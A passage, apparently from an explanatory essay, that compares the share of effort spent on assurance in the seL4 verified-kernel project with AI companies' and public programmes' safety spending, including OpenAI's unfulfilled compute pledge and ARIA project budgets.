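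Assurance's share of the seL4 work falls to 84% without the reusable tools. These percentages are only roughly comparable, because a formal specification is also part of the design, and AWS's engineers wrote code and proofs together. MIRI's fictional expert would add at least 50% to the schedule of a project that would otherwise take less than four years, making assurance at least a third of the total time.

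A similar percentage for AI would depend heavily on what counts as safety. Training a model to follow instructions makes it safer, but also a better product. A company could count all of that work and report a large share, or count only research on catastrophic risks and report a small one. The share could also differ depending on whether it is measured in staff costs or computing costs.

OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power for work on the most dangerous kind of AI but never delivered it, according to sources in a 2024 article by Kahn listed in gwern.net's *'AI safety' tag*. That figure is not directly comparable with the 90% for seL4, which is a share of labour.

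Public programmes report absolute amounts, which are easier to interpret. ARIA's eight cybersecurity projects average £2.75 million each, somewhat less than the inflation-adjusted cost of seL4 and its correctness proof. Companies also support outside research. OpenAI and Microsoft, for example, support the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

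Spending a larger share would not by itself bring AI up to the standard of seL4. The kernel's developers knew what they wanted to prove and spent most of their money proving it. Alignment researchers are still looking for a statement worth proving, or for other evidence that would justify the same confidence. If Christiano is right that people have made little effort so far, the lack of a solution is only weak evidence that none is within reach, but it is also no reason to expect one before developers build a system they cannot correct.
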